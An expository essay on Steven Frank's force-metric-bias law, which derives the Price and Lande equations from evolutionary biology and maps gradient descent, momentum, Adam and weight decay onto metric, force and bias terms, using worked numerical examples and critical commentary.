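# Momentum, adaptive optimizers and weight decay as terms of selection equations

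## The Price equation and the rules that train neural networks

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average into two parts, one due to some members becoming more common than others and one due to changes in the members themselves. The American scientist George R. Price published it in 1970. Biologists use it to describe natural selection, but its derivation applies to more than living things. An optimizer is the rule a computer uses to adjust the numbers inside a neural network during training.

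Steven A. Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, fits natural selection and most of the common optimizers into one formula in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). In this formula, each step of change is a metric times a force, plus bias, plus noise. How good the fit is depends on details of both the Price equation and the training rules, which require only some algebra and a little calculus.

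### Splitting the change in an average

Price came to biology late. According to Lachmann's *The Price Equation*, he was briefly famous nationally in 1955 for an article in *Science* against supposed experimental proof of extra-sensory perception, then turned to computer-aided design, and moved to the United Kingdom in 1967. There he discussed kin selection with the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Lachmann calls the short paper that contains the equation important and controversial, and describes it as a generalization of two older results. Fisher's fundamental theorem relates the rate at which selection raises fitness to the variation in fitness, and Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favors helping relatives.

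The derivation starts from the definition of an average. Take a population with several variants, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Variant i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the value θᵢ for some trait, say body mass. The average is

θ̄ = Σ qᵢθᵢ

One step later (a generation, for instance) the fractions are q′ᵢ and the values are θ′ᵢ, so the average has changed by

Δθ̄ = Σ q′ᵢθ′ᵢ − Σ qᵢθᵢ

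Now add and subtract Σ q′ᵢθᵢ, which is the average the population would have if the fractions had changed and the values had stayed put. Collecting terms gives

Δθ̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)

This is already the Price equation. The more familiar version brings in fitness, wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, the factor by which variant i's share of the population grows. Since the fractions add up to one both before and after the step, the average fitness Σ qᵢwᵢ must equal one. The first sum then becomes Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ, or E(wθ) − E(θ), where E stands for the average over the original population. Because E(w) = 1, that is the same as E(wθ) − E(w)E(θ), and this is the textbook definition of a covariance. In the second sum q′ᵢ turns into qᵢwᵢ. So:

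Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

*Price's equation made clear* uses the usual names for the two terms, selection and transmission. Selection covers whatever happens through changes in frequency. Transmission covers everything else, and according to the article, the equation defines it mainly to set non-selective effects aside.

Biologists usually start by counting individuals. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as its births minus its deaths plus one, so that an animal that survives the year counts itself. Dividing this by the population's mean fitness gives the relative fitness w used above. Without that division, a population that doubled in size would seem to have doubled its average body mass as well.

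In a made-up example, three equally common variants have the values 1, 2 and 3, so the mean is 2. Their fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. After selection their fractions are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the mean is 1/6 + 2/3 + 3/2 = 7/3. Selection has raised the mean by 1/3, which equals the covariance of fitness w and value θ, E(wθ) − E(w)E(θ) = (0.5 + 2 + 4.5)/3 − 1 × 2 = 1/3.

Suppose every variant's value then shrinks by 10%, changing the values by −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The second term is (0.5 × −0.1 + 1 × −0.2 + 1.5 × −0.3)/3 = −0.233, so the new mean is 2 + 0.333 − 0.233 = 2.1.

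The plain average of the three shrinkages is −0.2. The extra −0.033 arises because the biggest variant shrinks the most and has also become the most common, so fitness affects the "transmission" term too. Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢθ′ᵢ instead would be equivalent to letting the variants shrink first and then changing their frequencies. Selection would then contribute 0.3 and shrinkage −0.2, for the same total of 0.1. It is a convention that Price's version weights the frequency changes by the old trait values and the trait changes by the new frequencies.

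*The 'algebra of evolution'* suggests that the Price equation arguably deserves to be called the fundamental theorem of evolution, since it holds for all biological entities at any scale. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists well-known theorems that follow from it, including the breeder's equation (below). The equation is this general because it defines fitness, w, as q′/q, which anyone can compute once the step is over. No measurement could conflict with this definition, and Frank calls it tautological. To forecast something, a population geneticist has to get w from somewhere else, such as a measured relation between body mass and survival, and the forecast can then turn out wrong.

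### Many traits at once: the Lande equation

In practice, biologists far more often use another form of the covariance term. A straight line fitted to fitness against the trait has slope Cov(w, θ)/Var(θ), so the covariance, which is the response to selection, equals the trait's variance times the slope. In the example, the variance of 1, 2 and 3 is 2/3 and fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of the trait, so the product is 1/3, as before.

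With several traits the variance becomes a matrix, and the slope becomes a list of slopes, each for one trait with the others held fixed. This is the Lande equation, after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, and Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, puts it at the core of the theory of how multiple traits evolve:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of trait means, β is the list of slopes (the selection gradient), and G is the genetic covariance matrix. The diagonal of G holds the heritable variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the heritable covariances between traits.

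Those other entries can greatly change the response to selection. Suppose G has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 in both other places, and that selection favours more of the first trait and less of the second with equal strength, β = (0.1, −0.1). The first trait's mean rises by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second trait's mean changes by 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0, although selection acts against it, because the variants with more of the first trait also tend to have more of the second. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, on the plant *Brassica rapa*, likewise separates the direct response, which comes from the diagonal of G, from the indirect response, which comes from the other entries. In *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, on wild red deer, G both scales the response and deflects it from the direction in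 which mean fitness would rise fastest.

Frank says that biologists often call Cov(w, θ) = Mf the Lande equation, but his M is the covariance matrix of the trait values themselves, while Lande's G contains only the heritable part of that variation. For a single trait, *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives the breeder's equation, in which the change in the mean is the heritability (the heritable share of the variance) times the selection differential (how far selection moves the mean of the parents). If selection raises the parents' mean by 1 cm and half the variance is heritable, the offspring's mean goes up by 0.5 cm. In Price's terms, Cov(w, θ) is 1 and the transmission term is −0.5. The Lande equation gives the sum of these two terms, so it equals Price's first term only when the offspring inherit all the variation.

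The slope β can also be read as a gradient, which brings it close to machine learning. For normally distributed traits, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines this selection gradient as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the trait mean. It is the uphill slope of the log mean fitness surface at the population's current mean.

The Lande equation gives one step of change. The next step requires the new G and the new β, and selection changes both. In the example above, selection alone cuts the variance from 0.667 to 0.556, and the 10% shrinkage then reduces it to 0.45. If fitness kept the same slope of 1/2, the next round of selection would add 0.225 to the mean, compared with 0.333 in the first. Frank describes the same effect in nature, where strong selection uses up the variation it works on and mutation can take a while to restore it.

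### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which engineers treat as one long vector θ. The letter is the same as before, but there is now a single θ instead of a population of them. Training changes θ in small steps, and what it tries to reduce is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, a survey and benchmark of optimizers, write it as an average over all N examples:

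L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

For a language model, the penalty ℓ on one prediction is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Frank uses a measure of performance, U, that increases as performance improves. For a network, U is the negative of the loss.

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Computing it over the whole training set for every step would cost far too much. Engineers therefore draw a small random sample, a minibatch, and average the gradient over that:

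gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the B examples in the minibatch

If the sampling is fair, gₜ equals the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero. The variance of the noise is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so making the batch four times as large halves the noise's standard deviation.

**Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** takes a step straight down the minibatch gradient:

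θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Stochastic gradient descent is meant to lower the loss with little computation, by taking many rough steps instead of a few exact ones. The learning rate η scales the steps and is the same for every parameter.

**Momentum** puts a running average of past gradients in place of the latest one:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ

Momentum is meant to keep parameters moving in directions where successive gradients agree and to damp movement where they cancel. The decay rate β₁, which lies between 0 and 1, is unrelated to the selection gradient β. With β₁ = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. If a parameter's gradient stays at 1, its average approaches 1, while if the gradient flips between 1 and −1, the average eventually alternates between about 0.05 and −0.05. Li and colleagues give this averaged form. Other versions omit the factor (1 − β₁), which is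 equivalent to using a larger learning rate when β₁ is fixed.

**Adam** gives each parameter a step size of its own. The name is short for adaptive moment estimation, and Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced it with two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

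All of this happens separately for each parameter. The square root of v̂ₜ is roughly the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so dividing by it lets parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

If two parameters have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about 0.001 per step, because scaling a gradient scales the numerator and denominator of the fraction equally. If a gradient keeps changing sign, the numerator shrinks while the denominator does not, so the parameter hardly moves. Kingma and Ba loosely call the fraction a signal-to-noise ratio.

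The third line of the recipe corrects the two averages, which start at zero and are therefore too small at first, v much more so than m. Without this correction, the first step would be about 3.2 times too long at the default settings. Kingma and Ba call it "bias correction", which is unrelated to the bias in Frank's formula.

**Weight decay** pulls every parameter a little way toward zero at each step. Added to SGD, in the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace to Hanson and Pratt in 1988, it reads:

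θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)θₜ − ηgₜ

Weight decay keeps parameters small unless larger values fit the data better, which often helps a network on examples it has not seen. With λ = 0.0001, a parameter with zero gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. The 10% shrinkage in the three-variant example was weight decay with λ = 0.1, applied to a population. Loshchilov and Hutter also built AdamW, the version of Adam that most engineers now use. It applies the decay outside Adam's rescaling.

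### What engineers use in 2026

Adam is twelve years old. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes Adam-style optimizers as the most common in pretraining, the long first phase of training modern large language models on bulk text. Most of Adam's serious rivals treat a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas Adam treats them as separate numbers. Muon adjusts the momentum matrix so that the step has about the same strength in each of the matrix's main directions. Shampoo rescales the gradient using running statistics on its rows and columns. SOAP uses similar statistics to rotate the gradient into better coordinates and then runs Adam there.

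*On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the most capable language models whose developers have disclosed an optimizer all use Muon, one of its variants, or AdamW, with the Muon family heavily overrepresented. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use Muon. It also says that embedding layers (the tables that turn words into vectors), output layers and single-number parameters are still trained with AdamW, so a model described as Muon-trained has usually been trained with two optimizers.

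Whether Muon beats AdamW depends on the task and on whether they are compared at equal data or equal training time. Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and held up at very large batch sizes where AdamW got worse. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) ran AdamW and Muon from the same starting points on two small language models and two image classifiers. Given equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. By measured training time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language, because the reference version of Muon spent more than half the training time on the optimizer's own arithmetic. A faster implementation could change the language result. In *Survey of Optimizers*, which reviews work up to August 2026, Xu (2026) concludes that matrix methods are a real advance but that no optimizer beats AdamW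 in every setting.

### Two recipes for a step

The Lande equation and Adam both multiply a slope by a matrix. In Adam, the slope is averaged and the matrix is diagonal, with scaling factors as its diagonal entries. Weight decay resembles transmission in that it changes the members of a population directly.

Unlike an evolving population, an ordinary training run has only one θ, so it has no frequencies, no fitness in Price's sense and no covariance between variants. Frank points out that natural processes set the covariance matrix in biology, whereas somebody chooses the metric in an algorithm. Breeders also have to measure G, while an engineer can read Adam's scaling factors directly from the computer's memory.

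It is hard to say what a common formula for selection and neural network training would add. The Price equation is true of any population, and an update rule fully specifies what the program does at each step, so anyone with the code and the data can already compute the next θ. Relabelling the terms would provide a shared vocabulary but wouldn't change that value. To tell us something new about a trained network, the formula would have to yield a statement about a training run that could have proved false, based on quantities fixed or measured beforehand.

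## Frank's case for one law of learning and selection

Frank presents his formula as a universal mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis" that an experiment could refute. After deriving it, he describes it as a notational way of partitioning change. He argues that it is valuable because it unifies fields that look unrelated. If evolving populations, Bayesian statistics and network training all take steps of the same form, it is less surprising that the same mathematical quantities recur in all three. Methods from one field might also help in another. For example, Frank suggests that techniques for estimating curvature may help biologists understand evolution.

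The law developed from Frank's earlier work. In *The Price Equation Program*, Frank (2018) argued that natural selection, thermodynamics, probability theory and mechanics share their basic equations because each describes a distribution whose total must stay at one. He called this "a broad framing of conjectures". In *Simple unity among the fundamental equations of science*, Frank (2019) explained the terms he later used in the law. Changes in frequency come from "direct forces", and changes in the members' values are changes in the "frame of reference". He also granted that the Price equation has no meaning beyond its split of the total, and that its generality does not change each field's known results.

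### Turning the Price equation into the law

The Price equation gives the change in a population's average as Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ). Frank rewrites each of these terms with a regression, which fits the best straight line through a set of points. For the first term he regresses fitness on the parameter:

wᵢ = a + fθᵢ + ζᵢ

Here f is the slope, a is a constant (Frank leaves it out, since constants do not affect covariances) and ζᵢ is the distance of variant i from the line. Least-squares fitting always leaves ζ uncorrelated with θ, so ζ drops out of the covariance. What remains has the same form as the Lande equation, with M the covariance matrix of the parameters and f the list of slopes:

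Cov(w, θ) = Mf

This holds exactly even if fitness is far from linear, but Mf gives only the change in the mean. Suppose three equally common variants with the values 1, 2 and 3 have fitnesses of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. The best-fitting line is flat, so f = 0, and the mean stays at 2. But selection halves the variance, from 2/3 to 1/3, by moving most of the population to the middle value.

For the second term, Frank regresses fitness on the changes in the parameters, Δθ. Because average fitness is one, E(wΔθ) equals Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ), and the regression turns this into

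E(wΔθ) = Cβ + γ = b

C is the covariance matrix of the changes, β is the slope of fitness with respect to the changes, and γ is the plain average change. In the previous section's example, with fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and a 10% shrinkage, γ is −0.2. C is about 0.0067 and β is −5, so Cβ, the extra shrinkage due to fitness, is about −0.033.

Noise enters differently. Frank adds it as a further term, ξ = √D ε, where ε is standard random noise and the matrix D stretches it by different amounts in different directions. The Price equation has no gap that this term could fill, because w records what actually happened to each variant, luck included. As Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, points out, the classical equation concerns the one set of descendants that actually appeared, and a stochastic version has to consider all the sets that might have appeared. Mf + b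 then describes the average outcome and ξ the departure from it. The full law is

Δθ̄ = Mf + (Cβ + γ) + √D ε

So far f is a slope of fitness, but a training program works with performance, U. When performance alone drives the frequencies, Frank sets each variant's fitness equal to its performance, scaled so that the average is one. With networks, where U is minus the loss, this scaling can favor the worse variant. For example, two equally common variants with losses of 1 and 3 would get fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, so the one with the higher loss would spread. Making fitness proportional to e raised to the power U avoids this problem, and f is then close to the gradient of U for a tightly clustered population.

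### Where the population is real

The law applies directly to Bayesian updating. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by that hypothesis's likelihood (how probable it makes the data) divided by the average likelihood. If we treat the priors as frequencies qᵢ and the scaled likelihoods as fitnesses wᵢ, this is the selection rule, q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ. The hypotheses do not change, so b = 0 and the mean moves by Mf, where M is the covariance of the prior.

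If you estimate a room's temperature at 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 1 reads 25, Bayes' rule moves your estimate to 24. In Price's terms, this change of 4 degrees is the metric, M = 4, times the force, f = 1. Frank gets the same metric and force for the Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule repeatedly to track something that moves. The filter's metric is the prior variance of 4, and its force is the 5-degree difference between the reading and the estimate, divided by the total variance of 5.

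For Gaussian processes, which apply Bayes' rule to whole curves, Frank factors the step differently. The metric is the variance *after* the update, 0.8 in this example, and the force is 5, the surprise divided by the error variance. The product is again 4. Both versions are correct, and both metrics are inverse curvatures, one of the prior and the other of the posterior. The size of the step therefore doesn't determine which variance is the metric.

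Engineers use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an optimizer that has a real population, when they cannot compute a gradient. It draws parameter vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by performance and moves the center of the distribution toward the better ones. Frank describes this step as approximately a covariance matrix times a modified performance gradient. Unlike natural selection, CMA-ES keeps the variance from collapsing. It also reshapes its covariance matrix to sample widely where the performance surface is nearly straight and narrowly where it bends.

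### Dropping the population

The argument so far requires a population, so it does not apply to a network in ordinary training, which has none. Frank extends it to such networks by arguing that M, f, C, β, γ and the noise are sufficient to calculate how far the mean moves, even without knowing the frequencies.

A population with two equally common variants at 1.18 and 2.82, in which fitness rises by 1/2 per unit, has a variance of 2/3, and its mean moves by 1/3, as in the three-variant example. The two populations have different members but the same M and f. Frank reasons that since the step depends only on M and f, their source should not matter either. In his words, "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix". M and f could be statistics of a population, an engineer's choices, or values that a program calculates for a single θ.

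Sufficiency means that many populations share an update, but it does not establish that a given update comes from a population. Frank does not need it to, because he keeps the formula without requiring a population.

Frank also describes the move as a limit in which the variants cluster ever closer to their mean and the regression slopes become gradients, which a training program computes. This explains the gradients well, but it cannot explain the metric in the same way, because the covariance matrix shrinks toward zero as the variants converge, and Mf shrinks with it. A real training step is not zero, so its metric has to come from somewhere else. Frank accepts this and says that "other aspects of geometric curvature" take the place of the covariances.

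The force f is still a slope of performance, and the metric M still stretches and rotates it. Frank requires proper metrics to be positive definite, so fᵀMf is above zero whenever f is not zero. Since fᵀMf is the first-order gain in performance from a step along Mf, a small enough step in that direction always increases performance.

When an algorithm updates a single vector θ, M is no longer a measurement. A population cannot respond to selection in a direction in which its members do not vary, however steep the slope, but an engineer can choose a metric that allows movement there. Frank presents this freedom as an advantage of algorithms. For a single vector, he says, the bias terms "lose their statistical meaning", and C becomes a metric for the space of bias vectors instead of a covariance. In a population, the data determine Mf and b separately once Price's convention is in place. With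 a single θ, the data determine only the total step, and whoever analyzes the algorithm decides how to divide it between force and bias.

Frank also extends the single-vector reading to nested learning. Applying the Price equation both within and between groups gives a force and a metric at each level. He reads the look-ahead optimizer this way. It runs several quick steps of an ordinary optimizer and then moves a stored copy of the parameters part of the way toward the result. He treats the quick steps as the change within a group and the partial move as selection and transmission between groups. But this case has only one group, so there is no variation between groups for selection to act on, and the resemblance is in the two timescales.

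### Why inverse curvature makes a good metric

Frank uses an optimization argument to determine which M is a good choice when the engineer is free to choose it. Of all the parts of his case, this argument best explains why useful algorithms look alike.

Suppose a step Δθ brings a first-order gain of fᵀΔθ and has a cost that grows with the square of its length. The cost is ½ΔθᵀAΔθ, where A is a positive definite matrix that makes some directions more expensive than others. The best step maximizes

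fᵀΔθ − ½ΔθᵀAΔθ

Setting the derivative to zero gives f − AΔθ = 0, so Δθ = A⁻¹f = Mf, where M = A⁻¹. Maximizing the gain at a fixed cost gives the same direction, and the cost sets only the step's length, which is why Frank writes that the best step is proportional to Mf. Geometers would usually call A the metric, since it measures the step, but Frank also uses the word for its inverse, M. If the cost is the same in every direction, M is a single number times the identity matrix, and the step is ordinary gradient descent.

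**Newton's method** takes the cost from the performance surface itself. Near the current θ, performance is approximately

U(θ + Δθ) ≈ U(θ) + fᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the surface bends. Near a peak the surface bends downward in every direction, so −H is positive definite and can serve as A. The best step is then (−H)⁻¹f, which is large where the surface is nearly straight and small where it bends sharply.

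Newton's method can be much faster than gradient ascent. The function U = −½(100x² + y²) is a long, narrow ridge with its peak at zero. Starting from x = y = 1, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 brings x to zero in one step, but y is still 0.37 after a hundred steps. With a step size above 0.02, x would overshoot further each time. Newton's method divides the slope in x by 100 and the slope in y by 1, so it reaches the peak in one step.

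The same formula can also fail badly. At x = 1 on the surface U = ½x², which curves upward, it gives a step of −1, to the lowest point. The cost is negative here, so the argument does not apply. Frank notes that algorithms typically modify the matrix in such cases or use a different metric.

**The natural gradient**, which the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, penalizes each step by how much it changes a probability distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For small steps it is approximately ½ΔθᵀGΔθ, where G is the Fisher information matrix, so the best step is proportional to G⁻¹f. For example, the penalty for changing a coin's chance of heads by 0.001 is about 25 times as large when the chance is 0.01 as when it is 0.5, so for the same f, the natural gradient takes smaller steps near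 zero.

Engineers usually apply this cost to the distribution of a network's outputs. Frank applies it to weights on alternative parameter vectors, but a network with a single parameter vector θ has no such weights. He acknowledges that calculating G then requires an "arbitrary assumption", and suggests giving each vector a weight proportional to e^(kU), where k is a constant. With k = 1, G is the average of −H over the weighted vectors, so the natural gradient becomes an averaged Newton's method. The average is safer than the curvature at a single point because G does not depend on the choice of coordinates and is a proper metric, which the local Hessian may not be. Frank adds that a local estimate is sometimes better, or just easier to compute.

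I find the Newton half of this argument more informative than the general half, because any positive definite M is optimal for some cost, namely the one with A = M⁻¹.

The argument determines a metric only after someone chooses a penalty. The penalty in Newton's method has its own justification, since it is the performance lost to the surface's curvature.

The link back to biology is that variance is also an inverse curvature. The narrower a bell curve is, the more sharply it bends at its top, and for a normal distribution the inverse curvature of the log probability is exactly the variance. But this is the curvature of the distribution of variants, whereas Newton's method uses the curvature of performance. The two agree if the variants are distributed according to their performance, as in Frank's exponential weights. In a natural population, mutation, mating and past selection shape the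 covariances, and nothing in the derivation ensures that these match the fitness surface.

Frank also has an optimality result for populations. He measures the size of a change in frequencies by Σ(Δqᵢ)²/qᵢ, the squared Fisher–Rao length, which equals the variance in fitness. With each variant's fitness held fixed, selection raises mean fitness more than any other change of the same length. He equates this gain with fᵀMf, which is correct when fitness is a linear function of the traits. In the example with fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, both are 1/6. With fitnesses of 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the variance in fitness is 0.5 but fᵀMf is zero. Frank's 2018 article distinguishes the two by splitting the variance in fitness into an explained part and a residual.

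### Describing, inferring and calculating

Every process has a starting state, a rule for change and a final state. Frank separates three uses of the mathematics according to which of these is unknown.

In the descriptive use, both states are known and fitness is defined as q′/q, so selection takes the best possible step for its length more or less by definition. In the inductive use, someone observes both states and tries to infer the forces behind the change, as a biologist does when estimating f from which animals survived. Frank regards natural selection as inductive because variants that do well become more common, so the population comes to carry information about what worked. The deductive use starts from a known state and rule and calculates the next state. Most evolutionary theory works like this, and so does a program that trains a network.

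The Fisher metric is a consequence of notation in the first use, an estimate from data in the second and a design choice in the third. Only the second and third can go wrong. If a biologist measures f in a wet year and uses it to forecast a dry one, the forecast may fail, but that would be evidence against the assumption that f stays the same, not against the law. Frank made the related point in 2012 that the Price equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population over many generations, and that any other exact expression for the same change would need the same extra assumptions.

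### The chain rule and causes

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, looks for something more basic underneath the Price equation and finds the product rule, which he treats as a form of the chain rule from calculus. For changes of any size it reads

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. Replacing b and x with a list of values and a list of frequencies gives the Price equation. Replacing them with the effects of genes on fitness and the frequencies of those genes gives Fisher's fundamental theorem. Suppose half a population carries a gene, and that carriers have a fitness of 1.1 and the rest 0.9. The gene's effect is 0.2 and its frequency rises by 0.05, so the first term is 0.01, which is also the genetic variance in fitness. If crowding meanwhile lowers everyone's fitness by 0.01, the second term is −0.01 and mean fitness does not change at all. Fisher credited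 natural selection with the first term only.

Economists use the same split, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. For example, two groups might have pay proportional to their schooling. The first group averages 14 years of schooling and earns $2,000 for each year, while the second averages 12 years and earns $1,500 for each, so the average gap is $10,000. The difference in schooling accounts for $4,000 of the gap at the first group's rate, but only $3,000 at the second group's. The arithmetic does not determine which figure is the effect of schooling. In a comment and opinion piece in *Evolution Letters*, Frank writes that economists' lessons about choosing a reference group apply to every decomposition of this kind.

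Frank treats the split as pure algebra, which takes on causal meaning only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and decides what to hold fixed in a what-if comparison. He cites work by the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka that gives the Price equation such a causal reading. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, rejects their account, arguing that it ignores hidden common causes for the sake of simplicity and introduces a poorly supported counterfactual. He argues that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side would do better.

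Frank's boldest claim in the article is that backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's gradient, uses the same principle. He asserts the connection without deriving it. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward, multiplying slopes. In a tiny network with h = ax and y = bh, the slope of the loss with respect to a is its slope with respect to y, times b, times x. This is the chain rule, but the version for nested functions, which gives slopes at a point instead of dividing up a completed change. Backpropagation also supplies only the force, and leaves the metric and the bias to the optimizer.

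## How momentum, Adam and weight decay fit the law

To fit an optimizer into the law, Frank writes out its update step and sorts the terms. The current gradient is the force, whatever multiplies it is the metric, and anything left over is bias. He assumes very large batches, so he can drop the noise term ξ. With small batches, ξ would include the sampling error in the gradient.

His notation differs a little from the engineers'. His gradient gₜ is the uphill slope of performance, so each rule adds its step instead of subtracting it. Since β already stands for a slope, he writes u for the decay rate of the gradient average (β₁ in the usual recipe), s for the decay rate of the squared gradients (β₂), and c for the small constant ε. His assignments are:

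| Rule | Force f | Metric M | Bias Cβ | Bias γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | gₜ | ηI | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay | gₜ | ηI | 0 | −ηλθ |
| Momentum | gₜ | η(1 − u)I | 0 | ηu·mₜ₋₁ |
| Adam | gₜ | η/(√vₜ + c) | M·u·mₜ₋₁/(1 − u) | 0 |

### The simpler rules

In gradient descent, I is the identity matrix, so the rule multiplies every slope by the same η. A population would have this metric if its traits were uncorrelated and all had variance η.

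For weight decay, Frank starts from the update Δθ = η(∇U − λθ). The term η∇U is the force times the metric. The term −ηλθ pulls the parameter toward a "prior" value, here zero, and he puts it in γ because it doesn't depend on performance. He says that parameters which improve performance only weakly end up close to the prior. For example, suppose performance is −½h(θ − 1)², so that the best value of θ is 1 and h sets how sharply performance falls as θ moves away from it. The parameter comes to rest where the gradient h(1 − θ) equals λθ, at θ = h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.1, a parameter with h = 10 settles at 0.99, and one with h = 0.01 settles at 0.09. Engineers can often delete parameters like the second.

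Weight decay is the rule closest to the Price equation. When the three variants with a mean of 2 all shrank by 10%, γ was −0.2 and Cβ was about −0.033. A single parameter at θ = 2 with ηλ = 0.1 has the same γ but no Cβ, because that term came from fitter variants shrinking by more than the others, which requires more than one variant.

Momentum takes slightly more work, because the running average mₜ mixes the current gradient with older ones:

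Δθ = ηmₜ = η(1 − u)gₜ + ηu·mₜ₋₁

Only the first term contains the current gradient, so M = η(1 − u)I and the second term is the bias, γ. With u = 0.9, the metric is a tenth of its value in gradient descent with the same η. Under a steady gradient of 1, the force contributes 0.1η to each step and the bias contributes 0.9η. If the gradient then drops to zero, the bias keeps moving the parameter, by 0.9η, then 0.81η and so on, for a total of 9η.

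Frank justifies momentum by arguing that when past gradients consistently favor a direction, they provide information about the shape of the surface that the gradient at one point cannot. He notes that momentum uses this information to bias the update rather than to build the metric.

### Adam, with a worked step

Adam's metric is a diagonal matrix with an entry η/(√vₜ + c) for each parameter, where vₜ is the running average of squared gradients. These entries are always positive, so M meets Frank's requirement for a proper metric. He sets C equal to M, which means that the same matrix rescales both the current gradient and the history, and he sets β = u·mₜ₋₁/(1 − u) and γ = 0. Adding the two terms gives

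Δθ = Mf + Cβ = η/(√vₜ + c) × [gₜ + u·mₜ₋₁/(1 − u)] = 1/(1 − u) × ηmₜ/(√vₜ + c)

AdamW would fit in the same way, with γ = −ηλθ instead of zero, since its weight decay acts outside the rescaling.

It helps to put numbers in. The ones below are made up for illustration, and the calculation is not Frank's. Take two parameters whose current gradients are 1 and 0.1. Their previous averages are 0.5 and 0.05, and the values of √v are 1 and 0.1. Let u = 0.9, η = 0.01 and c = 0. Then:

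- M has 0.01/1 = 0.01 and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 on its diagonal.
- Mf = (0.01 × 1, 0.1 × 0.1) = (0.01, 0.01).
- β = 0.9/0.1 × (0.5, 0.05) = (4.5, 0.45).
- Cβ = (0.01 × 4.5, 0.1 × 0.45) = (0.045, 0.045).
- Δθ = (0.055, 0.055).

Both parameters move by the same amount, although one gradient is ten times the other, because the metric is ten times larger for the parameter with the smaller gradient. Gradient descent with the same η would have moved them by 0.01 and 0.001.

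The bias supplies 0.045 of each 0.055, or 82% of the step. That share would be 90% if the previous averages had equalled the current gradients, and zero if past gradients had cancelled out.

Now suppose both gradients change sign, to −1 and −0.1, with everything else as before. Squaring removes the sign, so M stays the same. Mf becomes (−0.01, −0.01) and Cβ is still (0.045, 0.045), so both parameters move by +0.035, against the current force. A small enough step along Mf always improves performance, but a step along the bias may not, and in Adam the bias is often most of the step.

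### A history in place of a population

Frank classifies algorithms by where they get their information. Natural selection and CMA-ES use many parameter vectors at one moment, which he calls spatial scope. Newton's method uses one vector at one moment. Adam uses one vector at many moments, so in his account it substitutes temporal scope for spatial scope. The optimizer's past positions serve as the population, and averages over the gradients at those positions supply the momentum term and the metric.

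He makes the same comparison with the Kalman filter, which also carries its metric forward from one step to the next. The filter does this with an explicit model of how the tracked system moves, whereas Adam only averages past gradients.

This idea has some merit. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS recover curvature from the history of a single vector by comparing how far the parameters moved with how much the gradient changed. If a parameter moves by 0.1 and its gradient falls from 10 to 9, the curvature there is about 10, and the method can use that to scale the next step without computing a second derivative. An optimizer that wanders around one region for a long time also samples that region somewhat as a scattered population would, and Frank makes a similar argument about noisy search.

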